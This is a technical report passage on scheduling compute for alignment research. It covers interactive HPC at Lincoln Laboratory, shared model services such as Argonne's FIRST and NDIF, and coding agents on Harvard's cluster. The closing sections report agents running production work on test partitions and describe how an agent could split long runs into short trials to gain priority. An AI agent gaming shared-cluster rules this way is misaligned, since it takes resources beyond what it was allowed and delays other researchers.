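MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre in Massachusetts, runs its whole supercomputer much as Isambard-AI runs its small interactive pool, and most jobs start within seconds. The laboratory started its supercomputing centre in 2003 to give engineers more power than a desktop computer without making them wait in a batch queue. Mullen, Reuther and colleagues (2019) report in *Lessons Learned from a Decade of Providing Interactive, On-Demand High Performance Computing* that interactive jobs typically last between five minutes and three hours. Many of the activation edits and short fine-tuning runs described earlier take that long or less.

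*Optimizing Diverse Workloads and System Resource Usage with Slurm* (Byun, Arcand and colleagues, 2023) uses round numbers to illustrate how immediate starts leave nodes idle. A batch system keeps 90% of its nodes busy, but users wait an hour for each hour of computing. An interactive system starts jobs without a wait but uses only half its nodes. The laboratory has spent two decades trying to keep waits short without leaving nodes idle.

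### How Lincoln Laboratory starts jobs quickly

The oldest method is to limit how many processor cores each user can occupy at a time. The original limit was about an eighth of the machine's cores, and users could email staff to ask for a temporary increase. The limit usually left some cores free, although eight users at their limits could still fill the machine.

The limit makes large sweeps slower. In 2020 the laboratory had 225 nodes with two GPUs each. If the same rule applied to them, one user could run seven eight-GPU jobs at once, and the 96-run sparse autoencoder sweep would take 14 rounds.

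A slow scheduler can delay jobs even when nodes are free. When the laboratory added 648 nodes with 64 cores each, its first attempts to launch a program on 40,000 cores took 30 to 60 minutes (Reuther, Kepner and colleagues, 2018, *Interactive Supercomputing on 40,000 Cores for Machine Learning and Data Analysis*). A traditional scheduler treats each core as a separate slot, so it has to place, start and clean up tens of thousands of tasks.

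The laboratory switched to whole-node scheduling, so the scheduler handles one task per node. The user states how many nodes to use, how many processes to run on each, and how many threads each process needs. A small program on each node then starts, monitors and stops the processes there. All the nodes launch their processes at the same time, so this step takes little longer on 500 nodes than on five.

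Staff also copied common software, including Python and TensorFlow, to each node's disk so thousands of processes would not all load it from shared storage. After these changes, 512 nodes could start 32,000 TensorFlow processes in 4 seconds and 262,000 copies of the numerical program Octave in 40 seconds.

Byun, Arcand and colleagues (2021), in *Node-Based Job Scheduling for Large Scale Simulations of Short Running Jobs*, measured how much time whole-node scheduling saves. They gave every core 240 seconds of work, so a job with no delays would finish in 240 seconds. These are the median times when the work consisted of one-minute tasks:

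| Nodes | One scheduler task per core | One scheduler task per node | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 283 seconds | 242 seconds | 14% |
| 64 | 317 seconds | 242 seconds | 24% |
| 128 | 443 seconds | 250 seconds | 44% |
| 256 | 442 seconds | 251 seconds | 43% |
| 512 | 2,768 seconds | 312 seconds | 89% |

At 512 nodes, the per-core method made the scheduler stop responding while it cleaned up finished tasks, which would have frozen everyone else's jobs. The team therefore ran that method's largest tests while the machine was closed to other users. The whole-node tests ran alongside normal work, so the comparison probably understates the whole-node method's advantage.

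Few alignment experiments would save this much time, because the saving depends on the number of tasks, and a fine-tuning run on eight GPUs has only a handful of tasks. For that kind of work, finding free nodes matters far more than launching quickly.

### Low-priority jobs that give way

The laboratory fills most of its spare nodes with preemptible jobs, which it calls spot jobs. Users can run spot jobs beyond their normal limits, so a large sweep can continue in the background.

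Slurm can preempt spot jobs automatically, but Byun, Kepner and colleagues (2020) found in *Best of Both Worlds* that this took too long. On idle nodes, a 4,096-core job started in about half a second. When the team first removed a spot job with a separate command, the new job started in about five seconds, still more than 100 times as fast as with Slurm's automatic method.

In daily use, the centre keeps enough nodes idle to cover one user's full limit. A new job starts on those nodes, and a script that runs once a minute then rebuilds the reserve by sending the newest spot jobs back to the queue. Older spot jobs therefore have a better chance of finishing. If two large jobs arrive within a minute, the second may have to wait for the script to free more nodes.

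The limit in the tests was 64 nodes, so a reserve of that size would be about 10% of the 648 nodes of that type. The owners of spot jobs are also worse off, because a job that returns to the queue loses any work since its last checkpoint.

Some users opened many interactive jobs and wasted the nodes they held. The laboratory responded by limiting the number of such jobs per person, and the 2023 slides by Byun and colleagues show a limit of two.

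### Sharing processors in turns

Lincoln Laboratory removes one job to make room for another, whereas oversubscription (OSub) lets a new job start on cores that another job is already using. In the doctoral thesis *Oversubscribing Scheduling* (Institute of Science Tokyo), Minami (2025) tested whether interactive and batch jobs could share a whole machine this way. The operator sets one parameter, the maximum number of jobs that may share a core.

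Two jobs on the same core take turns, so each should run at about half speed. Parallel programs can run much slower than that, because their processes have to exchange results, and a process may spend its turn waiting for another process that is paused. In tests, four standard benchmark programs ran 28% to 59% slower than half speed when their turns were uncoordinated.

Gang scheduling solves most of this problem by pausing and resuming all of a job's processes together. With it, three of the four programs ran at roughly half speed or better, and the fourth ran 20% slower than half speed.

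Minami then simulated entire machines, using job records from clusters at the University of Luxembourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The simulations compared sharing with a separate set of nodes for jobs that need a quick start. For those jobs, the Luxembourg results were:

| Arrangement | Jobs that had to wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of nodes reserved | 72% | 7.4 days |
| 5% of nodes reserved | 0.85% | 2.4 hours |
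| 10% of nodes reserved | None | None |
| No reserve, no sharing | 17% | 44 hours |
| Up to 2 jobs per core | 2.1% | 9.3 hours |
| Up to 4 jobs per core | None | None |

A 10% reserve and four-way sharing both eliminated the wait, but the reserve left fewer nodes for ordinary jobs. With 5% reserved, one 200-core job that needed 49 minutes of computing still waited more than eight hours. With four-way sharing, it started at once and finished in 98 minutes. Sharing lengthened the time to complete the whole Luxembourg workload by at most 2.5%. On the busier Karlsruhe machine, one quick-start job still waited about six minutes with up to eight jobs per core.

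Interactive sessions are good candidates for sharing because users spend much of the time thinking. Minami recorded 193 of them on Tokyo's TSUBAME3.0 supercomputer in 2022, and 71% used less than a tenth of one core on average. In simulations that included such sessions, Minami reports that both interactive and batch jobs performed stably even when interactive jobs made up 76% of the workload. The operator did not have to adjust the settings as the mix of jobs changed, whereas the operator of a machine with separate queues would have to divide its nodes again.

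Minami also tested sharing on a real cluster by replaying an adapted version of the Luxembourg workload with simulated interactive sessions. Sharing nearly eliminated the waits, and the remaining delays came mainly from jobs running more slowly when they shared resources.

### Why GPU training is harder to share

Minami measured programs that run on CPUs. GPUs are harder to share between training jobs because a paused job's data still has to be kept somewhere. Similarly, Lincoln Laboratory rejected Slurm's option to suspend jobs because it wanted each interactive job to have a node's full memory.

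Updating every parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model takes around 130 gigabytes of GPU memory, as noted earlier, so two 80-gigabyte A100s can hold only one such job. The scheduler could move the paused job's data out of GPU memory, but at an assumed 20 gigabytes a second, moving one job out and the other in would take 13 seconds. With one-minute turns, the GPUs would spend almost a fifth of their time on these transfers.

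Researchers who edit activations could share a GPU more easily. The same model takes about 16 gigabytes when nothing has to be trained, so four researchers could each keep a copy on one 80-gigabyte GPU while they study their results. They would slow each other down only when they ran experiments at the same time.

### What other centres offer

In 2024, Reuther and colleagues saw limited progress in replacing utilisation as the measure of a centre's success, but they describe more change in a 2026 review. Many centres have set utilisation targets below 90% or 95%, or leave certain idle nodes out of the calculation. Organisations including the US Department of Energy's Superfacility project, which connects experiments to supercomputers, and the American Science Cloud now put interactive jobs first on most of their machines.

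Most centres still confine quick starts to a small part of the machine. Jupyter notebooks, which let a researcher run code piece by piece in a web browser, are now standard, but many centres allow them only on nodes set aside for immediate use. Debug queues usually limit sessions to between 30 minutes and two hours.

Isambard-AI's interactive reservation, Perlmutter's preemptible jobs and Frontier's debug access, described earlier, are typical of what national machines offer. GWDG, a research computing centre in Göttingen, has an interactive queue and notebooks on shared nodes, with GPUs available. It reports that interactive jobs start significantly faster than others. But they made up only about 16,000 of the 3.5 million jobs it ran in a year, so the faster starts are weak evidence of how long jobs would wait under heavy demand. GWDG also offers preemptible jobs, but few people use them,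 and staff are looking for ways to reward those who do.

### Keeping ten nodes free out of 100

Suppose a centre has 100 nodes with four GPUs each and reserves ten of them for half-hour, single-node tests. Batch jobs would otherwise use 95% of those ten nodes' time, or 228 node-hours a day. If researchers run 144 tests a day, they use only 72 node-hours, so the reservation reduces the centre's total use by 156 node-hours a day.

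If a node-hour costs $8 and an hour of a researcher's work costs $50, the 156 lost node-hours are worth about 25 hours of work. Each of the 144 tests then has to save about 10 minutes of working time to make up for the loss.

The result depends heavily on how many tests people run and whether the centre gives the nodes back to batch jobs at night:

| When the ten nodes are free | Tests per day | Node-hours lost per day | Working time each test must save |
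|---|---|---|---|
| All day and night | 24 | 216 | 86 minutes |
| All day and night | 144 | 156 | 10 minutes |
| Ten working hours | 24 | 83 | 33 minutes |
| Ten working hours | 144 | 23 | 1.5 minutes |

Researchers can do other work while they wait, so the reserve is justified only if it avoids waits longer than these figures. If they lose a quarter of their waiting time, each test in the second row must avoid a wait of about 42 minutes.

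Some tests would have to wait for one of the ten nodes. With 144 tests in a ten-hour day, the nodes would be busy 72% of the time, and the many-server queueing formula gives an average wait of about three minutes.

The same ten nodes could serve five researchers like the one in the earlier three-month example, each running three two-hour jobs a day on two nodes. Each would complete three experiment loops a day, compared with one under a 12-hour queue. If the centre kept the nodes free only during working hours, the five researchers would gain ten loops a day in total, and the centre would lose about 35 node-hours of batch work a day.

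### Are idle nodes a waste of public money?

At 156 node-hours a day, the reserve in this example would take up about 228,000 GPU-hours a year, equal to nearly 23 of the UK's largest Gateway awards. A team that did not get one of those awards would have good reason to object.

But batch systems leave nodes idle too. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD*, a 2018 study of US machines, gives 80% to 90% as typical utilisation for systems that run large parallel jobs. Their schedulers keep nodes empty until enough are free for the next large job. If a centre accepts that idle time for large simulations, it can reasonably accept a smaller amount for short tests.

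Defenders of interactive computing also argue that utilisation is a poor measure of research. A run ruined by a bug raises utilisation as much as a decisive experiment does. Mullen and colleagues add that queues encourage people to submit many jobs with different parameters, which keeps the machine busy whether or not anyone needs all the results.

Nodes that count as busy may also be doing very little. In one example from the laboratory's 2023 slides, a user held five nodes whose ten GPUs were almost completely idle. Whole-node scheduling can make this worse because other users can't use a node's spare capacity.

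Lincoln Laboratory prefers to measure return on investment and often finds benefits of two to ten times the cost. The benefit it counts is the time users save by running programs in parallel instead of on a single processor. The costs include the machine, its administration, and the time people spend on training and adapting their code. A batch system would provide much of the same benefit, so this figure doesn't measure the value of immediate starts.

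A small reserve is much easier to justify than leaving half a machine empty. Running Jean Zay, which is in high demand, at 50% would shut out many projects. In the example above, a well-used reserve that returns its nodes at night reduces the machine's output by about 1%. Reuther and colleagues report broad agreement among practitioners that less than 10% of nodes is enough for most interactive users, though some doubt that this will remain true. A reserve also needs per-user limits, particularly now that automated agents can fill a test queue.

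## Shared model services: running experiments without a batch job

Even when a job starts immediately, a researcher has to load the model before using it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports timings from a node with four H100 GPUs, where Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter language model, took 44 seconds to load and two seconds to run an activation edit on 32 prompts. The 405-billion-parameter version can need 800 gigabytes or more of GPU memory, which takes at least ten 80-gigabyte GPUs. While studying a result, a researcher must either keep the GPUs and be charged for the idle time, or release them and then queue and load the model again for the next edit.

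A shared model service avoids both by keeping one copy of a model running and letting many people send requests to it.

Without such access, researchers tend to study small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 papers on the internals of open models. In 2019 and 2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times the size of the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times the size. They attribute part of the gap to cost and engineering difficulty, though some researchers would choose small models anyway because they are easier to understand.

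### What Alps staff found when AI users arrived

CSCS, the Swiss centre where the Apertus models were trained, gave AI researchers early access to its Alps supercomputer in 2023. The machine reached its full size of 10,752 GPUs in 2024. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic et al., 2025) lists seven problems that staff had noticed since the early access began.

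Many newcomers had never used a job queue, and their workarounds could slow down other people's work. Their projects included tasks that batch schedulers handle badly, such as exploring a model or running it for colleagues. Separate teams kept inventing their own fixes for the same slow or interrupted jobs. Users also wanted software they could move between machines. The storage system handled many small, random reads poorly. CSCS had less money and fewer staff than commercial providers, and it faced new security risks, including attempts to use Alps to crack captchas, which staff caught.

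Two of the remedies that could speed up experiments were already in use by May 2025. One was the software that divides Alps into separate clusters, including the Apertus team's, each with its own services.

The other was support for containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. A researcher on Alps describes the container in a short text file and names that file when submitting a job. The file can set up a connection for debugging the program from a code editor. Containers reduce the time researchers spend preparing software between runs, but each run still has to queue. Containers didn't remove all the software work either. Builds for Apertus, for example, were slow.

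A third remedy, only a proposal in 2025, comes closest to a shared model service. CSCS wanted to supplement the job queue with Kubernetes, software that runs services and restarts them if they fail. Under one plan, a chat website would run on cheap virtual machines and send requests to a language model on Alps GPUs. Without such a setup, users might have to occupy expensive GPU nodes with makeshift versions of the same services.

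Schuppli and colleagues were still working out how to manage logins, charge for use and design the interface. They also warned that CSCS can't guarantee academics uninterrupted service, and that its main purpose remains large-scale computing. It is unclear whether the model service has since opened to ordinary projects.

### Argonne's FIRST, from request to answer

Argonne has run a shared model service since July 2024. It began on Sophia, a cluster of 24 nodes with eight A100s each, using software called FIRST (Federated Inference Resource Scheduling Toolkit). Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues (2025), in *FIRST*, describe how it handles a request:

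1. The user logs in with an account from their own institution through Globus, a service that many research centres use for logins and file transfers. The login lasts 48 hours, and software can renew it automatically.
2. The user's program sends a prompt to Argonne's gateway, a web server outside the supercomputer. The gateway accepts the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, so existing programs need few changes. It checks the user's permissions and the request.
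3. The gateway forwards the request through Globus Compute, a cloud service for starting programs on remote machines. According to ALCF (2025), a small program on the cluster's login node receives it.
4. If the model is already in GPU memory, it processes the prompt at once. If not, the program on the login node submits a batch job, waits for the scheduler to assign nodes, and loads the model.
5. The answer returns by the same route. The model stays in memory until it has gone two hours without a request.

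Only the first person to request an inactive model has to wait in the batch queue. Users can check which models are running, loading or waiting for nodes, and choose one that is ready. Argonne can also fit several models on one node. A 70-billion-parameter model might use six of the eight GPUs, leaving two for smaller models.

### How long FIRST takes to answer

Tanikanti and colleagues tested FIRST with Llama 3.3 70B on one Sophia node. They sent 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For comparison, they sent the same prompts directly to vLLM, the program that runs the model inside FIRST, on the same type of node.

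| Load | Measure | Through FIRST | Directly to vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request a second | Median time to a full answer | 9.2 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| All 1,000 requests at once | Median time to a full answer | 46.9 seconds | 80.2 seconds |
| Highest loads | Requests completed per second | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Highest loads | Tokens produced per second | 1,677 | 1,054 |

At low load, the extra steps triple the time to an answer. At high load, FIRST is faster because its gateway feeds requests to the model at a manageable rate, while vLLM's own web server struggled with so many at once. This advantage may shrink as vLLM improves. Early versions of FIRST were much slower because the gateway checked for finished answers only every two seconds, spent another two seconds on each request repeating login checks and reconnecting, and could handle only nine requests at a time.

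When one copy of the model is overloaded, FIRST can start others on more nodes. In a separate test with all the requests sent at once, going from one copy to four cut the median time from 54.5 seconds to 16.0 and multiplied output by 2.9. Tanikanti and colleagues attribute the less-than-fourfold increase to how Globus Compute distributes requests.

Both tests in the comparison with vLLM began with the model already loaded, so the comparison leaves out the main benefit of a shared service for a researcher, which is not having to queue for eight GPUs first. FIRST makes it easy to follow Perez's advice to try a model by hand before fine-tuning anything. A researcher who sent 100 messages at one a second would get most of the answers within two minutes. A commercial service could be faster. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a median time of 2.0 seconds, compared with 16.3 seconds for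 the small Llama 3.1 8B on FIRST, although FIRST completed almost four times as many requests per second. OpenAI's per-user limits may have affected that result.

FIRST also accepts files containing thousands of prompts and runs each file as a separate batch job. One job processed 1,000 prompts with Llama 3.3 70B in 409 seconds. These jobs have to wait in the queue and load the model, so they suit large sets of prompts prepared in advance. In its first ten months, the service handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users, and 49 batch jobs accounted for 4.6 million of them.

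One team compared 15 models by sending more than 50,000 requests through FIRST. ALCF reports that this took about 40% less time than setting up each model by hand. An alignment team testing many models for the same behaviour could expect a similar time saving, since much of the work is setting them up.

In late 2025, only Argonne staff and ALCF users could use the service. Woodie (2026), in *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*, reports that it is now also open to scientists affiliated with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the Genesis Mission. They can use dozens of open models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families. The service also runs on Metis, a machine built for fast inference (running a trained model), and Argonne plans to add two Nvidia systems, Tara and Minerva. A university alignment researcher with no link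 to a national laboratory would probably need an ALCF award first.

A more basic limit for interpretability researchers is that FIRST users can't read or change the activations inside a model. The service returns text, or lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning, and runs only functions that its administrators have approved.

### Sending an edit to a shared model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an NSF-funded project led by Northeastern University, offers this deeper access. Researchers write experiments with NNsight, its free Python library, which lets them read or change almost any value inside a model. They can run the same code on their own computer or on NDIF.

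In the design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight first records the researcher's code as a graph instead of running it line by line. The graph lists the operations and the points in the model where each one reads or changes a value. NNsight can check the graph for errors, such as lists of the wrong length, before sending anything. It then sends the graph and the prompts to NDIF, which queues them for the chosen model.

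NDIF splits a large model across several GPUs and sends each one the whole graph. As the prompts pass through the model, NDIF carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen points, and it returns only the values the researcher asked to save. The edits apply only to that request, so the next user gets an unchanged model.

The graph makes sharing safe. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, an earlier system for similar experiments, lets researchers run any code inside the model's program. That code could interfere with other people's experiments, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. Petals spreads a model over volunteers' computers and sends activations to the researcher's machine for editing. NDIF was much faster than Petals in tests because it makes the edits where the model is running.

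### From Paris to Rome

One of the examples in the NNsight paper changes where Llama 3.1 8B places the Louvre. The researcher starts with two prompts:

- "The Colosseum is located in the city of"
- "The Louvre is located in the city of"

Without intervention, the model completes the second prompt with "Paris". The researcher sends both prompts together and asks NDIF to pause at the model's sixth layer. There, NDIF copies the activations at the last token of "Colosseum" and writes them over those at the last token of "Louvre". The remaining layers then run on the altered values, and the model completes the second prompt with "Rome".

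This suggests that by the sixth layer, the activations at that token already carry the information the model uses to name the city. The researcher can repeat the edit at each of the 32 layers to find where the information forms and where the model stops reading it from that token. The edit is one line of code, and only the layer number changes. NNsight can also bundle several passes into one request, so later steps can use earlier results without sending them back and forth.

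NDIF's guide to the version of *nnsight* released in November 2026 describes much the same way of working. The researcher writes the changes in the order they happen and adds a single setting to run them remotely. This makes it practical to fix mistakes on a small local model before using a large shared one.

### When a shared model is faster

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a four-GPU node that the researcher already had. Each edit used 32 short prompts:

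| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Loading on the researcher's node | 6.0 seconds | 43.6 seconds |
| Setting up through NDIF | 0.5 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| One edit on the researcher's node | 0.33 seconds | 1.99 seconds |
| One edit through NDIF | 1.00 seconds | 2.37 seconds |
| Edits needed for the researcher's node to catch up | About 9 | About 110 |

Each edit takes longer through NDIF because the request and the result travel over a network. The researcher's own node is therefore faster for a series of edits long enough to make up for the loading time.

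If the researcher waited 15 minutes in the queue for a node, the node would catch up with NDIF after about 1,400 edits on the smaller model, or 2,500 on the larger one. The attention-head test described earlier would need 2,000 edits with 32 prompts each. At the speeds measured for the 8-billion-parameter model, those edits would take 33 minutes on NDIF and 11 on the researcher's node, so NDIF would finish first if the wait for a node was longer than about 22 minutes. Longer prompts would change these times, and the tests did not include competition from other users.

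### Why short requests wait less

NDIF also has a queue. In the 2024 version, it ran requests to the same model one after another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU and found that the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. Response times also became less predictable. The researchers planned to process several users' requests together, which should reduce the delays.

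Even so, waits in this queue should be far shorter than in a batch queue, because the average wait depends on how long jobs last. At 90% use, the single-server formula from the first section gives an average wait of 36 hours for four-hour jobs, but only nine seconds for one-second jobs. A shared model can therefore be busy most of the time and still respond quickly, which is very hard for a batch system.

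Even a few long requests can make the average wait much longer. Suppose 99 requests in every 100 take one second and the other takes 100 seconds. If the model is busy 90% of the time, the average wait rises to nearly four minutes. The operator of a shared model therefore has good reason to limit long requests or send them to a separate copy.

The operator also has to decide how long to keep a model in memory when few people are using it. A model on eight GPUs occupies 192 GPU-hours a day even if nobody sends a request. If each researcher would otherwise hold eight GPUs for four hours a day, a shared copy saves computing time once more than six people use it. Popular models easily have that many users, but an unusual model that interests only one team does not.

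### NDIF's models and access terms in 2026

NDIF is free. According to NDIF's *Get Started*, researchers register for a key, which their programs send with each request. *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* features Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator. Users can ask NDIF to load other open models on demand, including checkpoints saved during training. Some models require permission from their developers in addition to the key.

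The computing time is for education and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Researchers elsewhere can install the software on their own machines, and the eDIF project proposed a similar service for Europe. NDIF (2025) also introduced Workbench, a website for exploring large models without writing code.

NDIF users don't need to apply for an allocation, so they don't have to wait for an award or use their hours before they expire. NDIF arranges the computing time for them. It runs on GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and, according to NSF, uses NAIRR resources. If NDIF lost its computing time, all its users would lose access at once.

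### Work that still needs a batch job

Shared services are a poor fit for experiments that collect a lot of activations. The activations for one of the sparse autoencoders described earlier take up about 33 terabytes. In one of the NDIF tests, the network carried about 60 megabytes a second. At that speed, the download would take more than six days. Producing the activations would also occupy an 8-billion-parameter model for about 86 hours on one A100, while other users waited. A batch job that collects the activations and trains the autoencoder on the same machine would work better.

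NNsight can run some training remotely. The paper includes code for training a probe (a small model that predicts something from activations) and for adding a small set of trainable parameters to Llama 3.1 70B. NDIF sends back the trained parameters when training finishes. Remote training suits quick tests on a few hundred examples. A fine-tuning run that takes hours would hold up other users, and one that updates every parameter would need its own copy of the model and much more memory. Pretraining needs dedicated GPUs from the start.

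Custom models are harder to share, and alignment researchers often study models they have altered themselves. A team might fine-tune a model to deceive users in a batch job, then want to make hundreds of short edits to see how the deception works. The edits suit a shared service, but no other team is likely to need that model. NDIF's on-demand loading could help if the team publishes its model. On FIRST, an administrator would have to add it. Either way, the model would occupy GPUs while the team studied each result. With FIRST's two-hour limit, a model on eight GPUs would use up to 16 GPU-hours in each pause before the service unloaded it. The next request might then have to wait in the batch queue.

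## Coding agents on Harvard's cluster: faster experiment loops

On Harvard University's research cluster, AI coding agents take about half as long as people to go from one job submission to the next. A coding agent is a language model with tools to read and edit files and run commands. It can submit a job, read the output, change the code and submit again on its own.

Zheng and colleagues reported the measurements in September 2026. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences Research Computing (FASRC) runs the cluster, a university system rather than a national one, with more than 1,740 nodes and about 2,000 GPUs. The study covers all kinds of computing, with no separate figures for machine learning.

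### Telling agents from people

The logs run from 7 July to 1 August 2026, when 1,611 users submitted about 7.1 million jobs and used 724,120 GPU-hours. Agents work under their users' accounts, so the researchers had to infer who was acting. Five times a second, they recorded the programs running on the login nodes, and they traced the chain of programs that had started each one. They attributed a program to an agent if the chain led back to a known one, such as Claude Code or Codex, and to a person if it led back to a terminal session with no agent involved. They excluded all other programs.

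Users who ran agents were 19.5% of those observed, but they submitted 55.8% of jobs and used 42.7% of GPU-hours and 29.1% of processor core-hours. Per person, they submitted about five times as many jobs as other users and used about three times as many GPU-hours. These shares may include jobs that agent users submitted by hand, because the paper attributes the shares sometimes to the users and sometimes to the agents.

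| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resubmit | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Loops completed within 10 minutes | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Loops completed within 1 hour | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Loops completed within 3 hours | 91.3% | 88.8% |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Jobs that finished within 1 minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Jobs sent to the test partition | 1.07% | 0.29% |

The study counts a loop when someone submits a job, checks on it, edits something and submits again. The measured time seems to include queueing, computing and editing, which the paper doesn't separate. Shorter jobs probably explain little of the 14-minute gap, since the median agent job ran for 193 seconds and the median human job for 278.

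Most cancellations led to a new submission. Agents often launched a job, inspected its early output, stopped it and tried a revised version. They also corrected some mistakes more reliably than people. After a job ran out of memory, agents requested the same amount again only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But a new agent session usually starts without the lessons of the last one. Among agent users whose jobs failed, 57% saw the same failure recur on a separate occasion, and each repeat can mean another wait in the queue.

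The test partition has 20 nodes that FASRC keeps for trying out code. According to FASRC's *Running Jobs*, each user can run up to five jobs there with immediate access, and using it does not lower a lab's priority elsewhere. Agents' heavier use of it is consistent with a preference for fast results. These nodes have no GPUs, but FASRC has a separate GPU test partition, where it divides A100s into 20-gigabyte slices, each just large enough for editing activations in an 8-billion-parameter model.

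### Different people, different habits

The study's most serious limitation is that agent users and other users are different people. Researchers who already ran many short experiments may have been the first to adopt agents. If, without an agent, they would have resubmitted after 20 minutes, the agents made them about 1.2 times as fast, not the 1.8 times that the medians suggest. Following the same researchers before and after they adopted agents would be a better test.

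The logs also cover less than four weeks of one summer. Sampling misses very brief programs, though Zheng and colleagues don't expect this to bias the comparison. An agent running on someone's laptop could be harder to identify, because only the commands it sent would appear on the login node. The study did not measure what anyone learned from the jobs, so fast loops may not have been useful.

### Why the queue matters more to an agent

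An agent can shorten the time spent reading results and editing code, but not the time a job waits or runs. Take a ten-minute test that a person needs 30 minutes to study and revise, and assume that an agent does the same work in three:

| Wait in the queue | Person's loop | Share spent waiting | Agent's loop | Share spent waiting | Agent's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 45 minutes | 11% | 18 minutes | 28% | 2.5 times |
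| 1 hour | 100 minutes | 60% | 73 minutes | 82% | 1.4 times |
| 12 hours | 760 minutes | 95% | 733 minutes | 98% | 1.04 times |

Better agents would not change this much. Even if editing took no time at all, the greatest possible advantage would be

1 + editing time / (wait + run time)

which is 1.43 with a one-hour wait. Cutting the wait from an hour to five minutes would make the agent's loop four times as fast.

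Zheng and colleagues do not report how long jobs wait on Harvard's cluster. In an April 2026 example from FASRC's guide, the scheduler expected a four-hour job on 32 processor cores to start about 18 hours after submission. One example doesn't establish the typical wait, but it shows that waits can be long.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a project in which one agent ran roughly 100 experiments in sequence on a shared cluster over about ten weeks to improve the design of an image-recognition model. The agent edited the code for each experiment in under a minute. Queueing and training took about 90% of the ten weeks, and Safdar and Saadeldin call the queue wait "often the dominant component" of a cycle.

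The totals suggest that this was true mainly of the short runs. The agent ran one experiment at a time on at most two GPUs, so its 2,400 GPU-hours required at least 1,200 hours of training. Queueing and training together took about 1,510 hours, so the 150 jobs waited at most 310 hours in total, or about two hours each on average. The median substantial run took 2.5 hours, but the longest took six days.

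The project also shows that more experiment loops don't necessarily mean more progress. The first change the agent tried produced about 80% of the total accuracy gain on the first set of test images. Dozens of later experiments achieved little until the team gave the agent access to research papers and changed some of its instructions. A shorter queue would have brought the agent to that plateau sooner but might not have helped it improve further.

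### What agents do to everyone's queue

Faster loops create more jobs, which can lengthen the wait for other people. Suppose a cluster is 80% busy, and the researchers responsible for a quarter of its work adopt agents and use 50% more computing time. The cluster would then be 90% busy, and the upper limit on the average wait given by the many-server formula would double for everyone.

Recorded GPU-hours came to about 60% of what 2,000 GPUs could supply in the period, so Harvard's GPUs were not full on average. But the two main GPU partitions open to all users have a total of only 232 GPUs, and many of the others belong to particular labs. The queue for the shared GPUs can therefore be long while other GPUs are idle. Researchers outside those labs can use the labs' idle GPUs, but only for preemptible jobs.

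FASRC applies fairshare to whole labs, so if one member's agent runs hundreds of jobs, everyone in the lab loses priority. Past use loses half its weight every three days, so the lab's priority recovers quickly once the agent stops. However, an agent that works through nights and weekends may leave little time for that recovery.

Agents also burden the scheduler, which has less time to start jobs when it is busy answering queries. At Harvard they checked on their jobs 3.18 times per submission, compared with 1.87 for people, and among the heaviest users the gap was as much as 14-fold. *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the UK's Isambard-AI, describes programs that queried the scheduler ten times a second and saturated it as the machine approached full use in spring 2026.

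### Priority for short trials

Researchers usually check several short trials before committing to a long run, so delaying the trials delays the whole project. Centres could give trials priority, but Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent could then get priority for a long computation by splitting it into five-minute jobs and saving its progress between them.

The incentive to split long runs this way would be strong. A ten-hour run submitted as an ordinary job would take 22 hours if it waited 12 hours to start. Split into 134 five-minute trials, it would finish in 13.4 hours, assuming each trial waited one minute to start and spent 30 seconds loading and saving. Splitting the run would use about 12% more computing time, and the scheduler would have to place 134 jobs instead of one. The scheme is hypothetical, but the researchers did see agents running production work on test partitions.

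A daily limit on trials would help, but it is hard to set. With a limit of 20, the disguised run would take a week, but an agent that resubmitted every 16.3 minutes would reach that limit with genuine trials in less than five and a half hours.

Zheng and colleagues want schedulers to identify genuine trials, limit their length and size, and withdraw the priority from users whose jobs no longer look like tests. They also propose limits within the agents' own software to keep an agent from flooding the queue. They leave open how to recognise a genuine trial and where to enforce the limits. Dividing GPUs more finely could make room for more trials, since 44% of the GPU jobs they examined used little of either the chip's computing power or its memory.

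To reduce polling, they suggest that the cluster notify agents when a job changes state. Offering notifications may not be enough. In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows* (2026), agents could subscribe to them but more often paused for a time they chose themselves. They often overestimated how long a job would take, which can add delay to the loop. Safdar and Saadeldin avoided this delay by making the agent stop after each submission and using a small script to restart it when the job ended.

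### Rules at national centres

By late 2026 several national centres had published rules for coding agents. The centres generally allow agents, hold users responsible for what their agents do, and charge the agents' jobs to the users' projects. Their rules differ on where an agent may run and whether it may submit jobs unsupervised.

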